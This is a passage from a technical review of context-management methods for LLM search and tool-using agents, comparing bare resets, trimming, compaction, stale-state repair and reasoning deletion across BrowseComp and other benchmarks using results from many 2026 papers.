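In the restarted conversations, the user had supplied all the information and could supply it again. An agent that searches the web has to find its own information, and a bare reset deletes what it has found. Even so, developers report that bare resets raise scores by 10 points or more on the best-known test of web search. Much of that gain comes from extra searching that the reset makes possible, so how to interpret it depends on what else the agent could have done with the same effort.

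### Why search questions fill a context

OpenAI's BrowseComp, from 2025, consists of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. Each answer is a short string, such as a name or a date, and the question describes it only through indirect clues. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a question of this kind. It asks who in 2005 governed a state that shares its state bird with another state, has the lowest population density in its country and has a border of over 800 km with a neighbouring state. The agent settled on Alaska and noticed that two of the three clues didn't fit. By then, its reasoning was full of details about American state birds and borders, and it named Alaska's governor anyway. The right answer is Shilendra Kumar Singh, who governed Arunachal Pradesh in India.

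Such searches produce a lot of text. Each query typically returns ten results, and the agent then opens the promising pages. In the harness of *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training open models, a single page can add as many as 95,000 tokens. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *LoHoSearch* that DeepSeek-V4-Flash made an average of 35 tool calls in the BrowseComp runs where it answered correctly. Unsuccessful runs are often longer.

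BrowseComp also suits resets better than most tasks do. Many of the pages in the history concern candidates the agent has ruled out. Once the agent finds the right candidate, it can usually check it against the clues in a few steps, even if it has forgotten the rest of the search. Losing the history would do far more harm to an agent writing a report that has to combine findings from 40 pages.

### How the bare reset became a standard baseline

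The name Discard-All comes from *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek's technical report on its model of that name. The model has a 128,000-token window, and its context exceeded that limit on more than 20% of BrowseComp questions. It scored 51.4% with full history and 67.6% with a bare reset each time the context passed 80% of the window. Compaction at the same threshold scored 60.2%, in runs that averaged 364 steps.

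A reset at 80% of the window affects only runs that pass about 102,000 tokens, so most of the 16-point gain probably comes from questions where the full-history agent would have hit the limit and stopped. That agent would fail those questions however well the model handled long inputs, so the result is only weak evidence of context rot.

*GLM-5* (2026), the report on a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, describes much earlier clearing. The developers had seen accuracy drop substantially beyond 100,000 tokens. They first tried keeping only the last five rounds of tool results, which raised the BrowseComp score from 55.3% to 62.0%. They then added a bare reset whenever the trimmed context still exceeded 32,000 tokens, and the score rose to 75.9%. The combination did better than bare resets alone at every compute budget they tried. They chose the 32,000-token threshold after testing several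 values, and if they ran those tests on BrowseComp, the final score is slightly inflated.

*QuarkMedSearch* (2026), which describes a medical search agent, reports that an overflowing context often means the agent chose a poor search plan early on and has kept making unproductive calls since, so restarting can do more than free up space. After a bare reset, the agent can use whatever remains of its tool budget. This added 10.6 points on BrowseComp and 9.6 on its Chinese counterpart, BrowseComp-ZH, where the agent reached 67.1%.

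| BrowseComp score | Full history | With clearing | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 51.4% | 67.6% | +16.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.6% | 74.9% | +14.3 |
| GLM-5 | 55.3% | 75.9% | +20.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.0% | 57.8% | +20.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.8% | 59.2% | +21.4 |
| QuarkMedSearch | 47.0% | 57.6% | +10.6 |

The scores for Kimi, Claude and Gemini come from *GLM-5*. DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and QuarkMedSearch used bare resets, while GLM-5 combined resets with trimming. Harnesses and budgets differ between rows, so the table can't show which model benefits most.

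*Rufus-Air* rejects the practice of clearing the history and restarting from the question, arguing that it turns the token budget "into repeated independent attempts" and so raises the score by using more computation. It therefore reports one run per question on a fixed budget, to measure the search skill that training has produced. About 10% of its runs ended by exhausting the token budget or overflowing the window, and almost none of those were correct, so rescuing them could add at most about ten points. The objection is fair when comparing models whose developers used different amounts of computation. Tests that hold more factors constant are needed to determine whether extra computation also explains the benefit of clearing.

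### One model and one harness

In August 2026, Su, Pang and colleagues ran such a test in *When History Is Multimodal*. They varied only how the older history was treated, and kept the model (Gemini 3.5 Flash with reasoning), open-source harness, tools, prompt and stopping rule the same. The context window was 128,000 tokens, and clearing began at 64,000. The text tests had 700 questions: 200 from BrowseComp (called BrowseComp-EN below), all 289 from BrowseComp-ZH, 100 from XBench and 111 from Seal-0, with three runs each.

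Besides the usual methods, they tried their own, which turns the older history into pictures of text that the model reads through its image encoder. On the tests with images or data tables, the pictures also include the original photographs, crops and charts. The table gives each method's score, with the average tokens per run in brackets. These counts include input and output but not text that the provider had cached.

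| Test | Full history | Bare reset | Trimming | Compaction | History as images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-EN | 59.8% (1.03M) | 71.3% (0.79M) | 73.8% (0.71M) | 71.7% (0.70M) | 75.8% (0.57M) |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 79.0% (1.15M) | 82.6% (0.62M) | 79.6% (0.73M) | 81.0% (0.66M) | 82.3% (0.52M) |
| XBench | 71.7% (1.65M) | 70.7% (1.01M) | 69.7% (0.99M) | 70.7% (1.05M) | 69.0% (0.79M) |
| Seal-0 | 56.2% (1.27M) | 56.5% (1.00M) | 54.4% (1.06M) | 56.5% (1.24M) | 54.1% (0.87M) |
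| All four text tests | 69.0% | 73.7% | 72.6% | 73.1% | 74.2% |
| BrowseComp-V3 (images) | 27.3% (2.61M) | 24.7% (1.14M) | 24.0% (1.34M) | 24.0% (1.66M) | 31.7% (1.22M) |
| MM-BrowseComp (images) | 23.3% (3.74M) | 21.8% (1.58M) | 26.0% (1.93M) | 21.0% (2.39M) | 28.5% (1.38M) |
| Data analysis (score from 0 to 1) | 0.38 (0.51M) | 0.40 (0.46M) | 0.38 (0.60M) | 0.37 (0.42M) | 0.41 (0.41M) |

Across the four text tests, the bare reset raises scores by a net 4.7 points. Nearly all of that gain comes from the two BrowseComp sets, with BrowseComp-EN alone contributing 3.3 points. On XBench, full history scores one point higher, a difference of three runs out of 300, and on Seal-0 the two are level. The 11.5-point gain on BrowseComp-EN is therefore a poor guide to how much the reset helps search in general.

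The token counts weaken the extra-budget objection. On the text tests, bare resets used 21–46% fewer tokens than full history while scoring higher or about the same. Counts that leave out cached text understate full history's token use, because full-history runs reread the most text. But two features of the protocol limit the comparison. Full-history runs can hit the 128,000-token limit, and the harness resumed runs up to five times when they exceeded their step or time budget, so the number of steps was not strictly equal.

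Full history beat the bare reset on both image-search tests, by 2.6 and 1.5 points. When the pictures of the older history contained only text, the agent scored 25.0% and 21.5%, almost exactly the same as after a bare reset. Adding the original images raised the scores to 31.7% and 28.5%. This suggests that the useful part of the history for these questions was mostly the images, which a text summary would also have lost.

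Su and colleagues tested the value of old history more directly on another 100 BrowseComp questions, with two runs each. One version of the agent kept only its recent steps, as after a bare reset. The other also received the older history as full-size images. Restoring the history raised accuracy only slightly, from 62.9% to 64.0%, but the agent used 20.4% fewer tokens and took 182 steps on average instead of 218. Without the history, the agent was apparently repeating searches to recover lost findings, so a bare reset can add work even when it barely changes accuracy.

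The size of the images mattered more than whether they were included. Accuracy was 71.0% with images at either 70% or 80% of full size. At 80%, the agent used 1.03 million tokens, 45% fewer than without the history. Su and colleagues suggest that full-size images add redundant detail that competes for attention, but they didn't test this explanation. With only 200 runs per setting, some of the difference may be due to chance.

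### Why several short attempts can beat a long one

An agent that forgets everything can outperform one that remembers if its first search was heading nowhere. Su and colleagues express this with a formula. Resets divide a run into K attempts. If q_j is the probability that attempt j fails, given that all the earlier ones failed, then

P(success within K attempts) = 1 − q₁ × q₂ × … × q_K.

Suppose a long attempt succeeds 50% of the time and a short attempt succeeds 25% of the time. If the short attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 44% with two attempts and 58% (1 − 0.75³) with three. It therefore takes three short attempts to beat one long attempt.

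If the three short attempts together take as many steps as the long one, the long attempt must be wasting some of its later steps. If it had kept up the success rate of its first third, it would also have reached 58%. The model may read a long context less well, or it may keep pursuing a wrong lead. The extra-budget objection is mainly that if the three short attempts take more steps in total, we can't use the comparison to judge the effect of the history.

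The 58% figure also depends on the attempts failing independently. If a short attempt instead fails half the time on half of the questions and always on the rest, the first attempt still fails with probability 0.75. But after a failure, the question is more likely to be one that short attempts always fail, so the second attempt fails with probability 0.83 and, if it does, the third fails with probability 0.90. The chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is then only 44%, and no number of attempts can raise it above 50%. Long attempts would be better if some of the questions that short attempts always fail need more findings than fit into a short attempt.

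A search run ends when the agent gives an answer, even a wrong one, so the agent makes another attempt only if the last one produced no answer. If each short attempt gives the right answer 25% of the time, a wrong one 15% of the time and no answer otherwise, a run of up to three attempts succeeds 49% of the time and no longer has an advantage over the long attempt.

Feng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSwing*, therefore split success into two factors:

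P(success) = η × ρ,

where η is the probability that the agent reaches an answer before its resources run out, and ρ is the probability that the answer is right, given that it reached one. In the last example, each attempt reaches an answer 40% of the time, so η is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. With ρ at 25/40, or 62.5%, the product is again 49%. Adding attempts raises η, while any benefit from a cleaner context should appear in ρ.

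They tested three open models on 200 BrowseComp questions, with a 128,000-token window and at most 400 turns. Bare resets raised success from 39.5% to 50.5% for GPT-OSS-120B, from 43.5% to 58.0% for DeepSeek-V3.2, and from 48.0% to 58.0% for Tongyi DeepResearch, a 30-billion-parameter model built for search. The gains were 3 to 9 points on BrowseComp-ZH and only 1 to 2 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions that depends more on reasoning.

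Agents that kept their full history were the most likely to give an answer (highest η), but the answers they gave were generally the least likely to be right (lowest ρ). Agents with resets answered less often and were right more often when they did. Because agents may finish easier questions under one method than under another, Feng and colleagues also compared answers on questions that a model had finished at every setting. The more context the harness allowed before each reset, the less often those answers were right, even though the turn limit stayed at 400. This is the paper's best evidence that cleaner contexts help, but it isn't conclusive, because an early reset also interrupts a failing search before the agent resorts to a guess.

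The hardest questions show how much interruption can matter. The next table covers the questions on which every method of clearing came into play.

| Questions finished, and answered correctly | Bare reset | Compaction | Trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B (122 questions) | 51, of which 35 correct | 68, of which 35 correct | 91, of which 43 correct |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (73 questions) | 40, of which 24 correct | 72, of which 22 correct | 53, of which 23 correct |
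| Tongyi DeepResearch (45 questions) | 11, of which 9 correct | 35, of which 9 correct | 42, of which 9 correct |

Tongyi DeepResearch had the same success rate with bare resets as with trimming, with nine right answers in each case. Those nine made up 82% of its answers with resets, compared with 21% with trimming, because the resets replaced wrong answers with no answer. This helps a user who would rather have no answer than a wrong one, but the resets used an average of 341 turns per question, compared with 153 for trimming.

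AgentSwing itself is a harness that, when the context passes its threshold, tries a bare reset, a summary and trimming in parallel. It lets each version of the agent continue for three turns, then has the model choose the most promising one. In one run, the history contained three wrong guesses about a rapper's identity and one fresh clue. The summary preserved a wrong guess, and the agent that was reset went back to broad searching, but trimming kept the clue and soon led to the answer. In another run, the model chose the reset. Choosing this way raised BrowseComp success to 60.0–62.5% for the three models. With a random choice, the two models tested succeeded on 51.0% and 56.5% of tasks, about the same as with a fixed method. The benefit of a reset therefore depends on what the history contains at that moment, which a rule based only on length can't take into account.

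### Agents that stop searching too soon

Running out of room is only one way for a search to fail. Xia and colleagues examined how four open models with windows of 200,000 or 256,000 tokens ended their searches. They divided the endings into four types:

- **Giving up.** The agent states that it can't find the answer.
- **An uncertain answer.** The agent names an answer, but its reasoning admits that some clues remain unconfirmed, as in the Alaska example.
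- **A confident answer.** The agent believes that its answer fits every clue.
- **No answer.** The agent reaches the context limit or the limit of 100 turns.

On 100 BrowseComp questions, no full-history run ended without an answer, but 45–58% of runs, depending on the model, ended with the agent giving up or giving an uncertain wrong answer long before the window was full. Xia and colleagues call these inconclusive failures. They were also common among failures on questions that the same model solved in most of its other runs, so the agents were often quitting searches they could have completed. A language model sorted the runs by outcome and agreed with human experts on 98.7% of 300 runs.

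Longer runs were more likely to end in inconclusive failure. Among runs of the same length, this outcome was generally more common when more of the agent's steps showed repeated failure or lack of progress. Difficult questions produce both long runs and many failed steps, so this pattern alone doesn't show that the history caused the agent to quit.

Better evidence comes from an intervention in which the researchers told an agent to keep searching, up to twice per run, when it gave up or gave an uncertain wrong answer. On BrowseComp, the rate of inconclusive failures fell only from 58.2% to 57.8% for GLM-4.7 and from 53.4% to 53.0% for Qwen3.5-397B. Letting the agents take more steps was evidently not enough while the old history remained.

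Clearing the history worked much better. The version tested deletes all tool results except the last, so it may leave some of the agent's own reasoning in place. Clearing started at 32,000 tokens on BrowseComp and XBench, and at 96,000 on BrowseComp-Plus, a variant where the agent searches a fixed collection of documents. All figures are averages over five runs, with full history before the arrow and clearing after it.

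| Model and test | Accuracy | Tool calls | Inconclusive failures | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, BrowseComp | 35.0% → 44.6% | 21.7 → 40.8 | 53.4% → 19.4% | 0.0% → 17.0% |
| Qwen3.5, BrowseComp-Plus | 72.0% → 76.3% | 14.8 → 21.0 | 23.6% → 22.2% | 3.0% → 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5, XBench | 56.2% → 60.0% | 12.5 → 19.8 | 20.4% → 9.2% | 0.0% → 5.0% |
| GLM-4.7, BrowseComp | 33.8% → 46.0% | 27.7 → 46.3 | 58.2% → 33.6% | 0.0% → 10.2% |
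| GLM-4.7, BrowseComp-Plus | 65.6% → 77.2% | 15.5 → 20.6 | 26.0% → 21.1% | 7.6% → 0.0% |
| GLM-4.7, XBench | 56.0% → 55.4% | 17.8 → 25.2 | 17.0% → 12.0% | 0.0% → 1.8% |

On BrowseComp, clearing reduced Qwen3.5's inconclusive failures by 34 points. About 10 of those points became right answers, and 17 became runs that never finished. Tool calls nearly doubled. Xia and colleagues conclude that clearing is a way to use more computation on a question, which agrees with *Rufus-Air*. Unlike in the DeepSeek result, the full-history agent here had plenty of room and the same limit of 100 turns, but it stopped anyway.

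Resetting later lost some of the benefit but used fewer calls. With a threshold of 64,000 tokens instead of 32,000, Qwen3.5 made 29.8 calls and scored 41.8%. The standard deviation between runs was over three points in both settings, so the difference in accuracy may be due to chance, but inconclusive failures clearly rose, from 19.4% to 41.2%.

### A smaller gain on harder questions

BrowseComp is becoming too easy for the strongest models. According to Zhao and colleagues, the best scores rose from 30% to over 90% in about ten months. A reset can't add more than ten points for a model at 90%, so all the large gains described above come from weaker or older models.

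Zhao and colleagues built LoHoSearch as a harder test for search agents. They turned Wikipedia into a network of 7.6 million linked entries. A program then chose obscure answers, along with clues that each fit several entries but together fit only one. People reviewed all 544 resulting questions. The best of 11 models, GPT-5.5, answered 34.7% correctly. Successful runs by DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 61 tool calls on average, compared with 35 on BrowseComp.

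They also compared ways of clearing the context on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with a 200,000-token window and an 80% threshold. In two conditions, the agent could submit an answer only after a separate check of whether it met all the clues.

| Method | BrowseComp | LoHoSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 58.8% | 10.0% |
| Compaction | 63.9% | 11.3% |
| Bare reset | 67.1% | 12.4% |
| Compaction with answer check | 67.8% | 15.4% |
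| Bare reset with answer check | 72.9% | 16.8% |

The bare reset added 8.3 points on BrowseComp but only 2.4 on LoHoSearch. Zhao and colleagues highlight a gain of 6.8 points on LoHoSearch, but 4.4 of those came from adding the answer check. They didn't test the check with full history, so it might have helped about as much without any reset. They take the small gains as a sign that current methods of clearing history can't support very long searches. But a modest relative improvement adds few points when the success rate starts low, and the bare reset increased the number of right answers by 24% on LoHoSearch, compared with 14% on BrowseComp.

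The retry account offers another explanation, because failures on LoHoSearch are strongly correlated. In a separate experiment, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered each question 16 times from scratch. A single attempt succeeded 9.3% of the time. If failures had been independent, at least one of the 16 attempts would have been right on 79% of the questions. The actual figure was 38.3%, which means the model failed all 16 attempts on most of the questions.

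Still, 38.3% is far above the 12.4% that the reset alone achieved. One likely reason for the gap is that the agent resets too rarely. It restarts only after filling 80% of a large window, and never after submitting a wrong answer. That would also explain why the answer check helped more than the reset. Choosing the most confident answer from the 16 attempts gave 24.6%, though this takes far more compute than one run with resets.

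### Cleaner context or more searching

Most of the gain from bare resets on BrowseComp seems to depend on extra searching, which the full-history agents usually didn't do because their window was full or they had given up. Giving both agents the same step limit therefore doesn't guarantee that they use equal compute.

Some comparisons set the same limit for every method. *ClueFlow* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) allowed GLM-5.1 up to 800 browsing calls on each of the 1,266 BrowseComp questions in October.

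| Method, with GLM-5.1 | BrowseComp score |
|---|---|
| Full history | 60.0% |
| Bare reset at 64,000 tokens | 63.2% |
| Trimming to the last five rounds | 66.6% |
| Trimming, plus a bare reset at 64,000 tokens | 72.9% |
| Recent steps plus a running record of evidence and candidates | 73.5% |

The bare reset gained only 3.2 points here, much less than in the developers' reports. The last method keeps the latest 20 turns and a structured record in which the agent notes what it has found, which answers it is considering and which clues remain open. The record serves as handoff notes, and with it the agent scored 10 points higher than with the bare reset. So deleting everything is not the best policy, even where it beats keeping the full history.

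The methods ranked differently with a smaller model. Qwen3-30B, which Wang and colleagues had trained on complete search histories, scored 28.6% on BrowseComp-Plus with full history, 29.6% with trimming, 35.1% with trimming and resets combined, and 41.8% with bare resets. For this model, the trimmed history seems to have been almost as harmful as the full one. This may be because trimming keeps the agent's own wrong conclusions, but the experiment doesn't test that.

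A tighter limit on turns favours keeping the full history. When Feng and colleagues lowered the maximum, clearing brought little benefit, and some methods did worse than no clearing, because a single attempt with a large context is more likely to reach an answer in a few turns. All the methods beat full history only when the limit was high. A developer limited to a short search is therefore unlikely to gain from resets. *LongSeeker* (2026) compared methods on DeepSeek-V3.2 at equal numbers of steps and found that an agent that selectively edits its own context did best, ahead of the fixed methods.

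The best way to test the extra-budget objection is to spend the same effort on parallel fresh attempts, which also start with a clean context but keep their full history to the end. *DeepSeek-V3.2* includes such a baseline, which runs several independent searches and takes the answer from the one with the fewest steps. It scored about as well as the bare reset but needed far more steps. Part of that difference is unrelated to context, because an agent with resets stops at its first answer, while parallel searches all run to the end. In the earlier example, with independent attempts and no wrong answers, both methods have a 58% chance of success, but the agent with resets makes 2.3 attempts on average and the parallel version always makes three.

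Xia and colleagues compared the two approaches at equal numbers of tool calls. They ran up to eight full-history searches per question, discarded those in which the agent gave up or gave an uncertain answer, and took a majority vote among the rest. For clearing, they used each model's best method, with up to four searches and the same vote. Clearing did better on BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus, where inconclusive failures are common. On XBench, where they are rarer, the parallel full-history searches did as well or better. Because the best clearing method was not the bare reset (for Qwen3.5 it was a system that delegates parts of the search to sub-agents), the comparison may overstate what plain forgetting can achieve.

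The reported figures allow a rough comparison between clearing the history and running the agent more than once. On BrowseComp, a Qwen3.5 run with clearing scored 44.6% and took 40.8 tool calls, slightly fewer than two full-history runs combined. Picking one of those two runs at random would give 35.0% on average. A majority vote over eight full-history runs scored 52.7%, or 62.3% after discarding the inconclusive ones, but the eight runs took about 174 calls. Clearing was the better use of a small number of extra tool calls, while a developer who can run many more could get better results from parallel attempts, or from combining them with clearing.

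Extra computation therefore explains part of the gain from resets, but not all of it. Telling a full-history agent to continue did not help, and Su and colleagues' agent scored 11.5 points more with fewer tokens. Neither result isolates the effect of a cleaner context, since a reset also frees the agent from a bad plan. That distinction matters more for theory than for deciding whether to impose resets, because a reset brings both effects.

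Outside web search, *AgentDiscover* (2026) also found that well-timed restarts help. Its agent proposes solutions to optimisation problems and stores each one with its score in a database that survives resets, so these are resets with handoff. After more than five proposals without improvement, a reset raised both the chance of finding a better solution and the size of the improvement. Four agents running in parallel found good solutions sooner than one, but there was no clear difference at equal spending.

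## Tool-using agents with outdated information in their history

Stale state is information in an agent's context that was true earlier in the task but no longer is. A web page usually stays the same for an hour, but a form, file or database that the agent is working on changes often, sometimes through the agent's own actions, and the earlier readings stay in its context. Unlike a distractor or one of the agent's own mistakes, a stale reading was correct when it arrived, so its wording doesn't show that it is out of date. Controlled tests confirm that stale state misleads agents. Whether clearing old material helps depends on what the harness removes, and most experiments remove only part of the history.

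### Readings that no longer match the world

Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, give a formal definition. Suppose an agent reads a resource R at step i and receives the observation o_i. The observation is stale at a later step j if it is still in the context C_j and a new reading would return something else:

stale(o_i, j) ⟺ o_i ∈ C_j and o_i ≠ read_j(R).

In one example, an agent reads a shop's settings file, which grants free shipping on orders of 100 or more. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50. When asked about an order of 60, the agent answers that shipping isn't free.

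To measure the effect of outdated information, researchers built 40 tasks from questions that require facts from several documents. They altered a fact in one or more files, then restored the original text as soon as the agent had read the altered version. The harness then left the history alone, added a warning that the file had changed, made the agent look at the exact change before answering, or repaired the history by updating or removing the outdated text. Only the answer based on the restored files counted as correct.

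| Correct answers out of 40 | Untouched history | Warning | Change shown | Outdated text repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 26 | 36 | 40 |
| GLM 5.2 | 15 | 23 | 31 | 40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 | 31 | 38 | 40 |

Runs with an unaltered history averaged four to six steps, so the outdated information caused harm in short contexts. The warning helped mainly when the agent acted on it. GLM 5.2 was right in 17 of the 18 tasks in which it reread the file after the warning, and in 6 of the 22 in which it did not.

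The design makes errors very likely, because the agent has just read the file and has no reason to doubt it. The test therefore measures how much harm an unnoticed change does, not how often such changes happen. A reset would probably have worked as well as the repair. A restarted agent would find the restored files, and in control runs on unaltered files all three models answered every question, in three to five steps on average. However, a reset with handoff could carry the old fact over in a note. The repair doesn't correct plans or summaries that the agent based on the old text.

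Current agents handle outdated information badly on realistic software tasks. *SWE-Shift* (2026) changes a coding agent's workspace while it works. In one group of tasks, the agent's evidence describes an earlier state of the workspace, and the agent must get current evidence before it edits anything or declares the work complete. All 17 systems scored zero on this group, and also on tasks where a tool or login session changed partway through. One of them, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 60.8% on another group, so the tasks aren't all beyond the models. But the zeros could also reflect strict grading, and they don't show whether a fresh start would help.

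### An expense form that changes with every entry

*Less Context, Better Agents* (Lodha, Pahlavikhah Varnosfaderani and colleagues, June 2026) attributes failures in office work to outdated information in the agent's history. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, tested GPT-5 on the company's accounting software. The agent received a hotel receipt and had to enter each charge on an expense form until the unallocated amount was zero. Every tool call returned a snapshot of the form, 500 to 3,000 tokens long, which the next entry made outdated. GPT-5 tended to stop and ask questions, so a second model played the user and answered them. Without this simulated user, GPT-5 completed only 8% of the tasks.

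With the simulated user in place, the researchers compared the full history with two shorter versions. One kept only the last five tool calls and their results. The other also included a short summary of the calls just before those five. They tested each version on 50 tasks, running each task five times, and sorted the failed runs by cause.

| | Full history | Last five calls | Last five calls and a summary |
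|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 71.0% | 79.0% | 91.6% |
| Tokens for 50 tasks | 1.48M | 0.54M | 0.55M |
| Hours for 50 tasks | 14.6 | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| Failed runs | 73 | 53 | 21 |
| Failures from stale state | 34 | 6 | 4 |
| Failures from stopping too early | 9 | 18 | 3 |
| Other failures | 30 | 29 | 14 |

The evidence for a gain from the summary is stronger than the evidence for a gain from trimming alone, where the 95% confidence intervals overlap (65–76% with full history and 74–84% with history trimmed to five calls). The token totals look too low. They average about 30,000 per task with full history, but the paper gives a range of 50,000 to 150,000 tokens for the history of a complex receipt, and the harness resends that history at every step.

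Lodha and colleagues argue that old snapshots mislead the agent about the current form. If so, trimming them should reduce stale-state errors but make the agent more likely to stop early, because the trimmed history may no longer show the remaining balance. The failure counts fit both predictions. The improvement was almost entirely in one type of error, which a general benefit from shorter input would not obviously explain.

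In the paper's example of a stale-state error, the agent enters a $180 room charge twice, supposedly because it relied on the first snapshot of the form. But that snapshot already lists the charge, so relying on it should have prevented the duplicate. The error could equally belong in the paper's separate category for duplicate items, which raises doubts about how reliably the researchers sorted the failures.

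Trimming also helped more on shorter receipts. It added 8.0 points on hotel receipts (median eight lines), 10.6 on travel receipts (three lines), and 13.8 on meals and gifts (two lines). Longer receipts produce more outdated snapshots, so the proposed mechanism alone would make trimming help more on them, although forgetting its progress also hurts an agent more on a long receipt. Keeping ten calls worked as well as keeping five (80.0% against 79.0%), even though it left more outdated snapshots in place.

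So stale state is a plausible cause of many of the failures, but the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of context length, because trimming reduced both. Replacing the old snapshots with irrelevant text of the same size would separate them. The three methods ranked the same way for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which completed 88.0% of the hotel tasks with full history, 92.0% with trimming and 94.5% with the summary. Trimming again saved tokens, but it raised the running time from 6.2 to 10.7 hours.

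### Keeping, compressing or removing the same record of failure

Comparing whole policies can't show what one piece of history is worth, because the runs differ in many ways by the time the agent finishes. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *When to Forget*, solved this in October by branching runs from the same point. Their agents worked on planning problems, such as choosing courses for a timetable or parts for a computer, in which a tool reports whether each choice satisfies the constraints. The researchers replayed a run's tool calls up to a checkpoint, verified that the environment was in the same state, and continued with three versions of the history:

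- **Keep.** The history stays as it was.
- **Compress.** A fixed template replaces the record of the latest two or three failures with a list of what failed.
- **Remove.** The failed calls and their results disappear, along with sentences elsewhere in which the agent mentions those failures.

Each version ran with the same three random seeds. The last column of the table gives the share of tasks in which removal lowered success at one or more checkpoints.

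| Success after the checkpoint | Keep | Compress | Remove | Tasks harmed by removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 96.3% | 81.5% | 73.0% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.5% | 80.8% | 90.1% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.5% | 89.1% | 91.3% | 24.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 73.9% | 67.7% | 72.6% | 31.1% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 91.9% | 88.3% | 90.1% | 5.3% |

Removing the record lowered average success for all five models, by between 1 and 23 points. Compressing it was worse than removing it for every model except the smallest. The published counts for Hunyuan-A13B show that 109 of 111 matched pairs of runs ended the same way with and without the record, and the other two succeeded only with it. Removal did help on some tasks, raising Qwen3-8B's success on course selection from 88.9% to 100% and GPT-OSS-20B's on computer building from 72.2% to 79.6%. However, it lowered GPT-OSS-20B's success on meal planning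 from 59.3% to 42.6%.

In a separate analysis of 286 checkpoints from 39 tasks, Chen and colleagues ranked the three versions by success and then by how quickly the agent recovered. Removal came first at 144 checkpoints, keeping at 94 and compression at 48. Success differed between the versions at only 90 checkpoints, so the ranking at the other 196 reflects only speed of recovery.

In one case, the value of a record of failed attempts changed during the task, even though its text stayed the same. Qwen3-8B had tried six courses for one slot in a timetable, and all six had failed. At step 15, with the slot still unfilled, the agent succeeded in all five runs that kept the record and in none that compressed or removed it. From step 17 on, every version succeeded. By step 27, compressing the record used 8% fewer tokens than keeping it, while removing it used 3.45 times as many, because the agent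 then needed 12 steps instead of two to find a valid course. This is only one case, and it is unclear why compression failed at step 15 when the summary named all six rejected courses.

The best predictors of harm described how the failure related to the agent's current work, such as whether the agent was still working on the same slot, whether it had since resolved the failure, and how much the plan had changed. A model using these features ranked a harmful edit as riskier than a harmless one 70% of the time, compared with 61% for a simpler set of features and 50% for guessing. Chen and colleagues used such predictions to decide when to edit, which kept success within 1.6 points of the full record but saved only about 2% of the tokens for Hunyuan-A13B. For Qwen3-14B, simply compressing records above a certain age kept the same success rate and saved slightly more.

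These results have limited implications for resets because Chen and colleagues used only tasks that the agent had already solved once with its history intact. Runs that kept the record therefore succeeded more than 90% of the time for four of the five models, so removing it could improve little. The selection excluded runs that were going wrong, where a fresh start should help most.

### Deleting old reasoning

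An agent's history includes its own reasoning as well as information about the world. In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) used a smaller model after each step to measure how predictable each paragraph of the reasoning was. The harness then replaced the most predictable 80% of paragraphs with a short marker and kept every action and tool result. Across 260 tasks, the agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, used 18.5% fewer tokens, and its average reward rose from 0.699 to 0.718 on a scale from 0 to 1 (0 to 100 in the table).

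| Reward | Code (80 tasks) | Office (50) | Security (60) | Web (70) | All (260) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reasoning kept | 77.0 | 81.8 | 47.8 | 72.1 | 69.9 |
| Most old reasoning deleted | 70.6 | 77.6 | 70.7 | 69.9 | 71.8 |

The whole gain comes from the security tasks. On the other 200 tasks, the average fell from 76.5 to 72.1. It's also unclear whether deleting old reasoning caused the security gain. In a smaller test with 20 security tasks, deleting a random 5% of the reasoning raised the score by 20 points, almost as much as the 23 points from deleting all of it. If old reasoning were the problem, deleting 5% should help much less than deleting everything. The unedited runs may have gone unusually badly, or the editing may have changed something else about how the agent worked.

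Small deletions also had large and irregular effects on cost. Removing 10% of the reasoning at random cut the input tokens over the whole run by 61%, while removing 20% cut them by only 44%. The deleted text accounts for a small part of these savings. A deletion can change the agent's next tool call, which changes the result it receives and every decision after that, including when it stops. Wang and colleagues call this trajectory amplification and derive a limit on it. Suppose that at each step the edited and unedited agents could still choose the same action with probability at least 1 − ε. Over K steps, the share of runs that diverge is then at most

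1 − (1 − ε)^K.

If ε is 2%, up to 64% of runs can take a different course over 50 steps. This doesn't necessarily lower the score, since the new course may be better. The agent's settings also made its choices partly random, so even two unedited runs would diverge, and some of the irregularity is probably due to chance.

Smaller experiments suggest when an agent can do without its earlier reasoning. Wang and colleagues checked whether the agent's conclusions existed only in its reasoning or also in code, files or tool results. The agent later reworked or replanned something 67% of the time when the conclusions existed only in its reasoning, compared with 36% when they also existed elsewhere. Comparing moments within the same task narrowed the gap to 20 points, with a wide confidence interval of 1 to 37. Once an agent had written its code to disk, clearing the reasoning left the final score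 unchanged at 0.759, although the agent then produced two and a half times as much new reasoning. Removing tool results caused more trouble. When the researchers hid an error message that the agent had already seen, it reran the command in all nine trials and got the same error. When the message was visible, the agent went straight to fixing the file.

### Removing finished episodes

If saved work makes the record of it redundant, a harness could remove each piece of history once the work it records is saved. Semenov and Dorofeev (2026), in *Beyond Compaction*, built a harness on this principle. The agent marks the start and end of each episode of work and labels it as exploration, such as searching and reading files, or action, such as editing them. For each action, it also names the explorations it relied on. When the context exceeds 80,000 tokens, the harness removes the oldest finished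 action episode first. It removes an exploration only after removing every action that relied on it, and it never removes the user's messages. The harness follows a fixed rule, so no model has to write a summary.

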